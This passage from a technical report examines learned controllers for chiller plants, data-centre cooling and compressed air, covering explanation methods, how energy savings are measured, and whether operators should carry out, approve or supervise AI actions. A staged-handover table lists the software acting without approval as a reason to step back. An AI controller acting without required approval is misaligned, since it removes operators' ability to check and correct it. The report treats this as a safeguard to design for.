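| 500 tons | 76°F | 73°F |
| 800 tons | 74°F | 70°F |

The plant is now at 800 tons and 60°F, while 500 tons and 66°F are typical.

An engineer can change an input and see how the suggestion changes. For example, if the engineer raises the wet-bulb reading to 66°F and leaves the load at 800 tons, the suggestion rises from 70°F to 74°F. This shows what the software would suggest on a more humid evening and whether it responds to the reading in a sensible direction.

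**Gradients.** A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. If it is 0.6 for the wet-bulb temperature, an error of 0.5°F in that sensor would shift the suggestion by about 0.3°F. Gradients therefore help show which reading the suggestion is most sensitive to, but they can miss a nearby threshold. If the software starts another pump at 820 tons, the gradient for the number of pumps is zero at a load of 800 tons. BCOOLER picks its suggested settings from a list of candidates, so they change in jumps and have no useful gradient. Engineers could calculate gradients of its power prediction instead.

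**SHAP values.** SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between an output and a reference among the inputs. The share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[f(B \cup \{j\}) - f(B)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders in which the $n$ inputs could change from their reference values to their current ones. $B$ is the set of inputs that change before $j$ in a given order, and $f(B)$ is the output when only the inputs in $B$ have changed. The share is therefore the average effect of changing input $j$. With the typical evening as the reference, changing the load first lowers the suggestion by 2°F, and changing it after the wet-bulb temperature lowers it by 3°F, so the load's share is −2.5°F. The wet-bulb temperature's share is the average of −3 and −4, or −3.5°F. Together they account for the full difference of −6°F. This answers "Why is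 tonight's suggestion different from the usual one?", and a different reference would change the shares. In practice, software averages over many reference states.

The software can also compare its suggestion with the operator's preferred setting by predicting what would happen at each. Suppose it suggests 70°F and the operator would rather stay at 74°F. At 70°F, the fans would use 25 kW more and the compressor 40 kW less, a net saving of 15 kW. The operator can then see why the software suggests a change, which is probably what they want to know. BCOOLER's networks predict total power but not the power of each machine, so they could give the 15 kW saving but not the reason for it unless its developers added those predictions. When the operator's setting would use less power, the comparison should show why the software rejected it, such as a predicted temperature too close to a limit.

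The contrast is a claim about the plant, which the operator can compare with experience. The other three methods describe how the suggestion depends on the readings. That helps an engineer find faults in the software, but an operator could know all of it and still not know whether 70°F saves energy.

### The compressed-air study

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used input changes, gradients and SHAP to examine a learned controller for the compressed-air system of a tool factory. The system has one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors of 30 kW each. Every five seconds, the controller takes the air pressure, up to five values of upcoming demand and each compressor's current output, and returns new settings. It loses reward for electricity costs, excess pressure and switching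 the fixed-speed compressor too often. The controller would set the compressors directly rather than advise an operator.

The researchers report that, in simulation, their policy used about 4% less energy than the controller installed at the factory. They built the simulator from two weeks of factory measurements, trained the policy in it, and tested the policy on the factory's recorded demand. Over one representative day, the policy kept the average pressure lower than the installed controller had, without exceeding the limit of 8 bar. Lower pressure takes less energy to produce, so a saving is plausible. But they did not run the policy on the real compressors, and a small error in the simulated power use could account for much of a 4% difference. The policy also appears to have been given the demand that the factory later recorded as its forecast, whereas a working controller would have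 to predict demand.

The researchers held the pressure at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. The policy's output rose smoothly with one compressor but jumped at certain points with three, as it would if the policy started another compressor when demand passed a threshold. Gradients averaged over 800 random states ranked pressure as the most influential input, usually followed by the first forecast value. SHAP values for 120 states mostly agreed, but in one configuration they ranked a compressor's current output above the first forecast value, reversing the gradients' order.

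The SHAP analysis explains the total output of all the compressors. An operator can't use it to find out why compressor 2 should run instead of compressor 3, because moving output from one to the other leaves the total unchanged. This may also be one reason the readings from individual compressors seemed unimportant.

Bezold and colleagues also calculated SHAP values for a policy after only five rounds of training. One compressor's output appeared more important than the pressure, which makes little physical sense. They conclude that such explanations are informative only if the policy has learned to control the system reasonably well. But SHAP may have described the policy correctly, in which case the strange ranking was a useful sign that the policy was bad. Engineers can look for such signs before deployment, but an operator who sees a neat chart may take it as a reason to follow the suggestion.

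### Answers from a language model

Operators would also have to know which method suits their question. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an operator types a question, and a large language model selects a method, such as SHAP or a simulation of an alternative action, and writes a short explanation of the result. For questions about a different control strategy, the language model also writes code for that strategy, and the software simulates it alongside the original policy.

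The researchers tested this on a simulated process with four connected water tanks and two pumps. They wrote 90 questions and repeated the test ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of the questions when its instructions included examples, and for 96.6% without them. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model they tried, chose correctly for 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without.

These figures cover only the choice of tool. An answer can still be wrong if the tool has a fault or the language model misreads the result, and the researchers assessed the written answers only qualitatively. They report correcting an error in their SHAP code, which made the values and explanations slightly different from those in the main text. They say their conclusions did not change, but an operator reading the original answer could not have noticed the error.

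In another example, a control action looked wrong because the water level in one tank at first moved away from its target, which happened because the tanks are connected. A user asked why the controller didn't do the opposite. In the main text, Kim and colleagues say that the opposite action reduced this initial movement in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2. According to the answer printed in their supplement, it amplified the movement and destabilised both tanks. Both explanations support the original action, but for different reasons. The researchers also note that the wording of answers can vary between runs, so a plant should keep the simulated curves next to the text.

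### Do explanations improve decisions?

A useful explanation should make people accept more good advice and reject more bad advice. Recent user studies have mostly found it easier to raise people's acceptance of advice than to improve their judgement of it. These studies did not involve plant operators, who know their equipment much better than a typical volunteer knows the task, so the results are only indirect evidence.

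In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of the incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much mistakes cost. In the earlier example, 90 good suggestions save $5 each and 10 bad ones cost $200 each. Following 4.7 percentage points more of the good suggestions would save about $21. The drop in overriding bad suggestions, if real, would cost $46 and more than cancel that gain, but if the drop were due to chance, the plant would keep the $21.

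Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen over the experiment. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better to follow it more often. People who were more confident before they saw the AI's answer were less likely to switch to it. An experienced operator may resist a surprising setpoint in the same way, but has better grounds for confidence than these participants had.

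*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, which is similar to a suggestion looking wrong to an operator. Participants switched to the AI's choice 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. They could somewhat tell good advice from bad, but these rates alone don't show how much the explanations helped them do so.

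Other research suggests that explanations can help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong, and notes that people are more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The reflection may have mattered as much as the explanations. In a control room, the software could ask operators what they expect a change to do before showing its own prediction, though they would have time for this only on important suggestions.

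Even an explanation that correctly describes how the software reached its suggestion can mislead if the software is wrong about the plant. In the earlier example of the miscalibrated chiller, BCOOLER may keep suggesting 47°F for a while after a technician corrects the sensor, and a SHAP chart could look normal. The screen would be more useful if it stated the software's assumption: "A setting of 47°F should give 45°F in the main pipe." An operator who knew about the repair could then see what was wrong.

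Operators can also check predictions afterwards. For the change from 74°F to 70°F, the screen could show a prediction that fan power will rise by 25 kW and compressor power will fall by 40 kW within 15 minutes. If compressor power falls by only 10 kW, the change has raised total power use by 15 kW, unless the load or weather also changed. One result proves little, but after a few dozen the operator would know how much to trust the software's predictions and in which conditions they tend to be wrong.

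## How much energy is saved, and how is the saving measured?

An operator can check the effect of one change within minutes, but the saving over a season is harder to establish. It is the difference between the energy the plant used, which a meter records, and the energy it would have used under its old controller. Researchers have to estimate the second figure because they can't repeat the season with the same weather and load, so every published saving depends on how they estimated it.

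### Weather, load and maintenance

Suppose the old rules run a chiller plant until the end of summer and a learned controller takes over in autumn, so that 70% of the baseline hours are hot, compared with 30% of the learned controller's hours. The table gives invented figures for average power.

| | Cool hours (kW) | Hot hours (kW) | Average as run (kW) | Average with equal time in each band (kW) |
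|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 400 | 800 | 680 | 600 |
| Learned controller | 340 | 760 | 466 | 550 |
| Saving | 15% | 5% | 31% | 8.3% |

The raw saving of 31% is larger than the saving in either kind of weather because most of it is due to the cooler season. Giving both controllers equal time in each kind of weather removes this effect and leaves a saving of 8.3%.

Even the corrected figure applies only to that mix of weather. If 70% of the hours were hot for both controllers, the saving would be 6.8%, and if 30% were hot, it would be 10.4%. The plant's energy use falls by 8.3%, rather than the 10% given by a simple average of the 15% and 5% savings, because hot hours use more energy and their 5% saving therefore counts for more.

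Maintenance can have a similar effect. Staff may well clean and repair a plant's chillers while preparing it for new software, and in a simple comparison the resulting improvement would appear to come from the software.

### Choosing a comparison

The quickest design is an on-off test, where engineers switch the learned system on and off within a day or so. The weather has little time to change, so a sharp jump at each switch is good evidence of an effect, as in Google's 2016 graph. But the test covers only that day's conditions and can miss slow effects. For example, a controller can look efficient for an hour by cooling less while the building gradually warms up.

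In a before-and-after trial, such as DeepThermal's, the plant runs under the old arrangement first and then the new one, so the measured saving includes the effect of anything else that changes in between. Staff may also turn to the software when the plant is running unusually badly, in which case the plant would probably improve somewhat without it.

A longer historical baseline evens out unusual days but makes it more likely that the season or the equipment has changed. Google's 2018 comparison used kilowatts per ton, which adjusts for the amount of cooling but not for how much power the conditions required per ton. In Schwedler's calculations, a chiller and tower with the better fan setting used 0.58 kW per ton at 90% load and 0.52 at 50%, when the condenser water was also cooler. Moving from a busy season to a mild one could therefore improve this measure by more than 9% under the same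 controller.

Researchers can also simulate what the old controller would have done. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) warns that even the best building models often mispredict energy use by 15% or more, an error as large as many of the savings they would be used to measure.

The same paper reviews 12 field studies of building control, which reported savings of 2% to 50%. Only five lasted more than two weeks. In the studies that controlled a whole building and compared measured energy use with a measured baseline, savings averaged 15%, weighted by study length. In the groups that met only one of these conditions, the averages were 26% and 36%. This gap is consistent with weaker designs exaggerating savings, but with only 12 studies of different buildings, other differences could explain some of it.

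### BCOOLER's two trials

Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER with Trane's rules, one day each, for three months at both the university and the commercial complex. Daily alternation means both controllers run in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also runs once on each day of the week every two weeks.

The team discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant might still have been responding to the other controller's settings. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within each band. They then averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time the plant spent in it. BCOOLER saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other. It is unclear from the description whether the team averaged kilowatts or percentages. In the invented example, that choice changes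 the result from 8.3% to 10%.

The baseline was demanding because engineers had tuned Trane's rules while preparing the sites for the trial. Luo and colleagues therefore expect BCOOLER to save more compared with an average plant. That is plausible, but part of the larger saving would come from the tuning, which a plant can have without learning software.

BCOOLER saved most in cool weather and at low load. In hot weather and at high load, the machines run close to full capacity, so there are fewer choices to improve. The annual saving is uncertain because the published breakdown for one site covers only 19 July to 1 November 2021. The percentage saving might be higher in winter and spring, but the plant would also have less energy use to reduce.

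The cumulative saving at one site grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that BCOOLER learned from more data, that software fixes helped, or that autumn weather left more room for improvement. The design cannot separate these explanations, because the software and the season changed at the same time.

Luo and colleagues report the two savings without confidence intervals. The controllers alternated for three months, which gives about 45 days for each, and hours within a day are too similar to count as independent tests. If daily energy use still varied with a standard deviation of 10% after adjusting for weather and load, the uncertainty on the saving would be about ±4 percentage points, so a measured saving of 9% would be consistent with a true saving of 5% to 13%. The trials are good evidence that BCOOLER saved energy, but weaker evidence that it saved more at one site than at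 the other.

### Offline learning in a production data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues reported energy savings of 14% to 21% for the offline-trained policy that directly controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms. They divided the units' energy use by the servers', which roughly adjusts for load. This ratio was 4.3% to 4.4% in Room A and 6.0% in Room B under the old PID controllers.

The lower and upper ends of the range come from different kinds of test:

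- In early May, the policy controlled four units in each room for 6.5 to 7.5 hours at a time. The ratio was 14% to 18% lower than at the same times of day two or three days earlier.
- In late September, it controlled six units in each room for six days, and the ratio was 16% lower in both.
- In the autumn, it controlled every unit, for about 55 hours in Room B and 24 hours in Room A. The ratio was 20% and 21% lower.

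The autumn percentages match a comparison with 7.5 hours of operation under the old controllers on 6 May, about six months earlier. By autumn the policy controlled more units, but the season had also changed. The researchers also recorded Room A just before and after the policy took over in November, which provides a better comparison. They report that the ratio fell significantly but do not give a percentage.

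They also ran the policy on four units in Room B for 14 days in June, then ran the old controllers for 14 days in July. The ratio was lower under the policy at every level of server load. This is stronger evidence than the short tests, although a change in the incoming water's temperature between June and July could have affected the comparison. Alternating between the policy and the old controllers from day to day would have largely removed that problem.

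Slower fans can explain the saving. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly. Fan power varies with the cube of speed, so slowing every fan by 5% to 8% would be enough to save 14% to 21%. The old controllers had rarely adjusted some of the fans, so better-tuned rules might have achieved some of the saving too.

The percentages cover only the air-cooling units, which used about 25 kW in Room A while the servers used 550 kW. Cutting the units' energy by 21% reduces the room's total by less than 1%. Opening the valves could also have moved some of the work to the chilled-water pumps. The researchers checked the pumps' frequency and the temperature of the incoming water, and neither changed noticeably. But if the same pumps supply many other rooms, one room's effect would be hard to detect.

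### Is reinforcement learning needed?

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler controller that Google tested on fans and water valves in a large data centre. The controller first made small random changes within a safe range for three hours, and used the results to learn a linear model that predicts temperatures and air pressures. It then used this model to recalculate the cheapest settings every 30 seconds.

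The researchers call this method both model predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning. It learns from the effects of its own actions, as reinforcement learning does, but it has no neural network and does not estimate long-run reward.

The study compared one day of this controller with a week of the existing PID controllers. A controller can lower its cost by cooling the servers too little, so the study kept only the readings where temperature and pressure were close to their targets, about 74% of the data. It then divided these readings into four groups by water temperature and server load. The new controller's cost was 31% lower than the PID controllers' when the water was warm and the load was high, but 12% higher when both were low.

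The cost calculated by the controller's own formula, which squares the fan and valve settings, was 17.9% lower overall, while the cost in dollars was 6% lower. A second version, which regulated the air temperature at the servers directly, saved 9.3% in dollars. Jadhav and Liu later cited the work as a 17.9% cost reduction, which makes the saving look about twice as large as the better dollar figure.

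Lazic and colleagues also trained the linear model on a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration. Its cost by the formula was 7% higher than with the exploration data, because the PID controllers had kept the plant too steady to reveal the effect of each setting. A few hours of planned changes to the settings may help a plant more than a more elaborate algorithm, if it can use only one of them.

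Direct comparisons of reinforcement learning and predictive control disagree on which is more efficient. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues tested each method on their 22-server test installation for six hours at each of three loads. Their reinforcement learning policy was more efficient than the linear predictive controller and never exceeded the temperature limit. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) cites a trial in a commercial test building where a predictive controller saved just over 50% and reinforcement learning saved 48%. Communication errors, which could affect either method, caused many of the controller failures in that trial. The paper also reports conflicting results from simulated comparisons.

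Jadhav and Liu's study of the Frontier supercomputer shows how much a plant might save with no learning at all. Frontier's pumps ran at roughly one speed in winter and a higher one in summer. The lowest safe flow follows from a short formula:

$$\dot m_{\min} = \max_i \frac{Q_i}{f_i\,c_p\,(42 - T_{\text{supply}})}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the heat from branch $i$ of the cooling loop, $f_i$ is its share of the flow, $c_p$ is the heat capacity of the coolant, $T_{\text{supply}}$ is the supply temperature and 42°C is the highest return temperature allowed. If the busiest branch carries 6,000 kW with 49.5% of the flow, and the coolant arrives at 22°C with a heat capacity of 3.5 kJ per kilogram per degree, the plant needs 173 kg of coolant per second. The pumps actually averaged 257 kg per second. In the model, using this formula alone saved 20.4% of cooling energy. A conventional optimiser that also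 chose the supply temperature saved 30.1%, but practical limits on how quickly settings could change reduced the saving to 27.8%.

Those limits allowed changes of up to 1°C and 50 kg per second every ten minutes. An operator who made changes hourly would probably lose more of the saving, but Jadhav and Liu did not test this.

The 27.8% saving is also less certain than the model's validation suggests. The model predicted the return temperatures to within about 3%, but its heat loads were calculated from those same temperatures and flows. The remaining error comes mostly from assuming a different heat capacity. The check is therefore weak evidence about pump and fan power, which determine the saving. If pump power varies with the square of the flow instead of the cube, the saving falls to 21.3%. The tower fans account for 73% of the baseline energy, and Jadhav and Liu describe their simplified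 fan model as directionally correct rather than exact.

These studies don't establish that reinforcement learning saves more energy than predictive control. The stronger argument for it is that it may avoid the work of building a detailed model for each plant, or handle effects that a simple model misses. A plant that runs its pumps at two fixed speeds should try better rules first, then measure how much more energy a learned controller saves.

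### The results together

The table includes both advisory systems and systems with direct control.

| System | Who applied the settings | Baseline | Duration | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Operators | Same site with recommendations off | One day shown | Measured | Up to 40% less cooling energy |
| DeepThermal | Operators | Efficiency at the start of each test | About 1 to 2 hours per test | Measured | Peak gains of 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points in boiler efficiency |
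| Google, 2018 | Software, with operators supervising | Past operation | About nine months | Measured | 12% better energy use per ton at launch, later about 30% |
| BCOOLER, Luo and colleagues | Software, with operators supervising | Tuned rules on alternate days | Three months at each of two sites | Measured | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Server-room policy, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues | Software | Existing PID controllers | 6.5 hours to six days per reported result | Measured | 14% to 21% less energy for air-cooling units, relative to server energy |
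| Linear predictive controller, Lazic and colleagues | Software | Existing PID controllers | About one day per version, against a week | Measured | 6% and 9.3% lower cost |
| Frontier, Jadhav and Liu | Nobody | Modelled past operation | One year of records | Simulated | 27.8% less cooling energy |
| Compressed air, Bezold and colleagues | Nobody | Installed controller | Recorded factory demand | Simulated | About 4% less energy |

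The percentages cannot be used to rank the results because they refer to different quantities and baselines. BCOOLER's saving is smaller than most of the others, but its trials had the best design. The two advisory systems have the shortest published tests.

Simulated results are common in this field. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) reported a 22% improvement over the controller built into a building simulator. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* counted 28 studies of data-centre control, of which 18 used only simulation and five used physical hardware or a working facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate. None of the 28 accounted for water withdrawal, although cooling towers evaporate water to remove heat.

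The review also points out that cheaper computing may increase demand. At the earlier example site with a PUE of 1.12, Google's recommendations would save 18 kW out of 1,120. If electricity is a fifth of the cost of computing, the cost of computing falls by about 0.3%. If demand rises by the same percentage, the extra work uses about 3.5 kW, leaving a net saving of 14.5 kW. The review proposes this kind of calculation but does not estimate how much demand rises when computing gets cheaper.

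### Why maximum gains flatter short trials

Each gain reported for DeepThermal is the peak efficiency minus the starting efficiency. Suppose the advice had no effect, and readings taken every five minutes varied randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A 90-minute test would have 18 readings, and the highest would be about 0.36 points above the starting value on average, which is more than the smallest reported gain of 0.31. Real readings change more gradually, which makes chance peaks smaller. The cooler exhaust gas at Langfang also suggests that efficiency did improve, but the peaks probably overstate the improvement.

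The average gain over a long trial is more informative than the maximum, which tends to rise with the length of the trial. Suppose efficiency rises by 0.5 points for ten minutes and then settles at 0.1 points above its old level. A short trial that ends soon after the peak can show a gain of 0.5 points, while the average over a full day is about 0.1. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the length of the trial in advance, allowing a fixed time for the plant to settle, and averaging everything after that.

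Picking the best of several tests has the same effect. The 21% from the server rooms is the highest of ten published comparisons, and Google announced a saving of "up to" 40%.

### Measuring the value of advice

Comparing energy use in the hours when operators followed an advisory system's advice with the hours when they did not can show a saving that the advice did not cause. Suppose the advice is useless, and operators follow it on quiet days, when the plant uses 400 kW, and ignore it on busy days, when the plant uses 800 kW. The comparison would show a saving of 50%.

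In a fair trial, experimenters decide in advance which periods will have advice and count all of them, whether or not operators follow it. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. If the plant averages 588 kW in periods with advice and 600 kW in comparable periods without it, offering the advice saves 2%. A manager deciding whether to keep the system needs this figure because it accounts for advice that operators refuse.

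If operators followed 40% of the suggestions, dividing the overall saving of 2% by 0.4 gives a saving of 5% when they follow them. But this calculation assumes that suggestions have no effect when operators refuse them. An hourly suggestion reminds operators to look at the plant even if they refuse it, and they may then notice a stuck valve or an unnecessary pump that the suggestion didn't cover.

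To separate the effect of the suggested values from that of extra attention, the plant can run some periods with a reminder to review the settings but no suggested values. Suppose average power is 600 kW in ordinary periods, 588 kW with reminders and 570 kW with full advice. Extra attention saves 2%, and the suggested values save a further 3%. If reminders alone achieved nearly all of the saving, the plant could use a timer instead of a learned controller. DeepThermal's published tests did not include this comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from an operator paying close attention to the boiler while researchers watched.

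Alternating days with and without advice works less well than alternating days did for BCOOLER. Excluding the two hours after a handover from the data allows for water temperatures to settle, but operators remember what they have learned. Google's operators could have kept using their new practices when the recommendations were off. If a practice saves 4% and operators use it every day, the difference between the two kinds of day disappears, even though the plant uses 4% less energy than before.

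A company with several similar plants could instead introduce the advice at different times, in random order, and compare the plants that have it with those still waiting. Operators at the waiting plants would not yet have seen the suggestions, so the comparison would include the effect of what operators at the other plants had learned from the suggestions.

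## Should people carry out the actions, approve them or only supervise?

Advice that saves energy can still take more of operators' time than the savings justify. Operators can enter each setting themselves, approve a change that the software then makes, or supervise software that acts directly. The right choice depends largely on how often the settings change.

BCOOLER produces up to 12 values every five minutes, so an operator entering them by hand would have up to 3,456 to type each day. At 10 seconds per value, the typing alone would take 9.6 hours. With hourly suggestions, there would be up to 288 values a day, which would take 48 minutes.

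Approving the actions takes much less time than carrying them out. If an operator spent 20 seconds on each set of 12 values, approval would take 1.6 hours a day on the five-minute cycle and 8 minutes a day on the hourly cycle. But that leaves less than two seconds per value, which is hardly enough time to read it, let alone judge it.

### Errors caught and errors added

An operator who enters settings by hand can catch the software's mistakes but can also add new ones. Suppose the software suggests 2,000 values a week and 1 in 500 is wrong, which makes four wrong values a week. The operator catches two of them but mistypes 1 in 1,000 values, which adds two errors. The plant still receives four wrong settings a week, as many as if the software had acted alone.

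With approval, the software enters the values, so the operator makes no typing errors. In this example, approval leads to fewer wrong settings than manual entry even if the operator catches only a few of the bad suggestions. But if the entry screen rejects most typing errors, so that only 1 in 10,000 accepted values is mistyped, manual entry lets through about 2.2 wrong settings a week, and approval does better only if the operator catches more than 45% of the bad suggestions. People may check less carefully when they only have to press a button, so manual entry could lead to fewer wrong settings in that case.

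| | Operator carries out | Operator approves | Operator supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes or longer | As fast as the operator responds | Seconds, if the equipment allows |
| Workload | Judging and entering every value | Judging every set of values | Watching for problems and taking over |
| Errors caught beforehand | Those the operator notices | The same, if the operator looks as closely | Only those that automatic checks catch |
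| Errors added | Mistyped, late or half-applied settings | Approval out of habit | Faulty commands, which can repeat quickly |
| Person closest to a bad action | The operator who entered it | The operator who approved it | Whoever set the limits, and the operator if there was time to intervene |

Manual entry suits decisions that are infrequent, not urgent and easy to reverse, such as setting a condenser-water temperature that will hold for an hour. If the operator enters it late or gets it slightly wrong, the plant wastes a little energy until the next change. Switching off a chiller that cannot restart for two hours is also infrequent, but a mistake takes much longer to undo. Approval suits this decision better because the operator can take time to decide, and the software can then carry out the steps in the right order. Neither arrangement suits a system that changes twelve settings every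 five minutes.

### Liquid cooling for AI servers

Some equipment needs a response faster than any operator could give. Servers that train large AI models can go from idle to full power within seconds, and many of them use liquid coolant to remove the heat. The coolant's temperature rise is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{\dot m\,c_p}$$

where $P$ is the servers' power, $\dot m$ is the coolant flow and $c_p$ is its heat capacity. Suppose 25 kg of water flows past a group of servers each second. At 210 kW the water warms by 2°C, and at 1,050 kW it warms by 10°C. A temperature sensor registers the change only after the warmer water reaches it, but a power meter shows it almost at once.

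Phaidra, a company Jim Gao co-founded after working at Google, sells a reinforcement learning agent that uses power readings in this way. In its March announcement, Phaidra (2026) claims that conventional PID control responds after three to five minutes, and that its agent cut the delay to under 10 seconds. The agent sends setpoints directly to the coolant distribution unit, which supplies coolant to the servers. The company also claims that in tests at live sites, temperature overshoots were 75% to 80% smaller than under well-tuned PID controllers. On its *Liquid Cooling Agent* page, it describes this as a drop from spikes of 5 to 6°C to about 1°C.

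These figures come from a white paper, *AI Agents for Liquid-Cooled AI Factories*, which the vendor, Phaidra, wrote with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Applied Digital, companies that make or run the equipment. The announcement doesn't say how many jumps in load the tests covered. The agent also appears to have had power data that the PID controllers did not use. Feed-forward control, a simple rule that increases cooling whenever power rises, might achieve much of the same improvement without any learning.

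The argument about speed holds even if Phaidra's figures are inexact. Volunteers in the formaldehyde experiment, even with advice, took one to two minutes on average to react to the first two faults. An operator who took that long to approve each change would cancel the benefit of a 10-second response at every jump in load.

### Where people still receive advice

Phaidra also sells advisory software called Prism. According to the company's *Products overview*, Prism tells operators what has changed in a data centre, why it matters and what they could do about it. The company presents Prism as the first step and agents that act in real time as the next. This division between advice and automatic action makes sense because a fault can take hours to diagnose and may need a repair that only a person can make.

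In other industries, GridOptions still offers plans to electricity grid operators, and Imubit describes a period in which its software gives advice before it controls a cement kiln. The reasons given for keeping people in charge include accountability, in the case of the grid, and letting operators see how the software behaves.

Cybersecurity is another reason to have operators carry out the actions. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI with the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends sending data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system permanent access back in. An advisory system can work this way because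 the operator brings its recommendations back into the plant. Direct control from the cloud needs a path into the network for commands, which an intruder could also use. Running the software on a computer inside the plant would reduce this difference in risk.

CISA and its partners also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. They warn that when AI acts directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. Taking part in decisions also keeps operators in practice for emergencies. For a chiller plant that gains little from changing its settings more than once an hour, these are good reasons to keep the AI in an advisory role.

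### When human execution is only nominal

The argument against having operators carry out the actions is that they may do so without really checking them. Someone with 3,456 values to enter has no time to judge them, and someone who lacks the software's forecasts may have no grounds for refusing. The operator then just copies values from one computer to another. The plant gets the delays and typing errors of manual control, and managers may wrongly believe that it also has a safety check.

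A plant can measure how often its operators catch bad suggestions. When operators must approve each action, engineers could occasionally insert a bad suggestion, with the software set to block it if the operator approves. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when. If they catch 2 of 20, the approval step adds little safety. If they catch 10, it is probably worth keeping, although with so few tests the true rate could be from about 27% to 73%.

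Nominal execution also holds the wrong people responsible. CISA states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but that doesn't specify which humans. It is reasonable to blame an operator for ignoring a rattling fan, but much less reasonable to blame them for a temperature forecast they could not check. The people who built the model, chose its limits and approved its use should answer for the forecast. A firm should decide who is responsible for what before an accident, and CISA recommends defining everyone's role in advance for the same reason.

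The records have to distinguish the system's suggestions from the operator's actions. When an operator types in a suggested value, the control system's log may show only the operator's name. CISA advises logging AI decisions under an identity separate from any human user's. In an advisory system, an investigator could also use the record of suggested and executed settings to see where a bad value came from. CISA also wants vendors to tell customers about any signs they find that their AI can give improper advice.

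Operators can also approve some actions and let the system carry out the rest. For AI that acts directly, CISA suggests requiring a person to step in when a safety threshold is reached, another sensor gives a conflicting reading or the plant's state changes. For example, a cooling controller could adjust water temperatures by itself within 2°F of their usual values, but need approval to go further or stop a chiller. The operator would then spend their time on the few decisions most worth checking.

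### Handing over in stages

A plant can change the arrangement over time, starting with the software in shadow mode, then moving to advice, approval and finally direct control within narrow limits. CISA recommends testing on separate equipment before shadow mode begins, first with simple tests and later with realistic hardware.

The stages provide different kinds of evidence. Shadow mode produces many decisions for engineers to examine, but none of them affects the plant. When operators act on the system's advice, engineers can see whether the predicted effects occur. The approval stage tests the path that carries commands to the equipment, while a person still approves or rejects each command.

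Advice alone produces too few decisions to justify direct control on a faster cycle. If engineers examine $n$ independent decisions and find no unsafe ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe decisions is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a plant wants fewer than one unsafe decision a month from a system that will make 8,640 decisions in that time. To show that the system meets this target, the plant needs about 25,920 decisions without an unsafe one. Shadow mode on a five-minute cycle produces that many in 90 days, while hourly advice would take almost three years. Software would have to do most of the checking and pass doubtful cases to engineers. The 90 days is a minimum, because consecutive decisions are too similar to count as independent and results from summer are weak evidence of how the system would perform in winter.

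CISA tells plants to set thresholds for returning to control without AI but doesn't give figures. The thresholds in this table are illustrative, for a chiller plant with independent trips.

| Stage | Move on when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | In 90 days that include high and low load, engineers find no unsafe choice | Not applicable, since the old rules still run the plant |
| Advice | Operators have carried out 300 suggestions, and 95% of temperature forecasts were within 1°F | Forecast errors double, or a suggestion reveals a missing limit |
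| Approval | In 30 days every approved command arrives correctly, and the return to the old rules works in every test | A command fails, or the software acts without approval |
| Limited direct control | Widen the range only after a full season within limits and a measured saving over advice | The plant exceeds a limit by more than the agreed tolerance, or operators override the same action twice in a week |

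Google's automated system began with a narrow range of settings, which Gamble and Gao expected to widen as the technology matured. They did not publish the conditions for widening it. Writing such conditions down in advance makes it harder to widen the range just because the project is late, or to ignore a warning because the savings look good.

How far the plant steps back from automatic control should depend on what went wrong. If the predictions are sound but commands are not reaching the equipment, operators can go back to carrying out the system's advice themselves. If the predictions are wrong, the advice will be wrong too, so the plant should return to its old rules until engineers have found the cause. CISA also recommends that emergency procedures include ways to bypass or replace a failed AI system. Operators need to practise these procedures regularly.

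Fast equipment cannot go through every stage, because advice isn't useful for a change that has to happen within 10 seconds. Phaidra's agents went from training in simulation to a live 100 MW cluster, and the company claims in a post that temperatures there became steadier within hours. Engineers could still run such an agent in shadow mode first, then let it control one cooling unit within a narrow range while the existing controllers run the rest.

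### What European law asks

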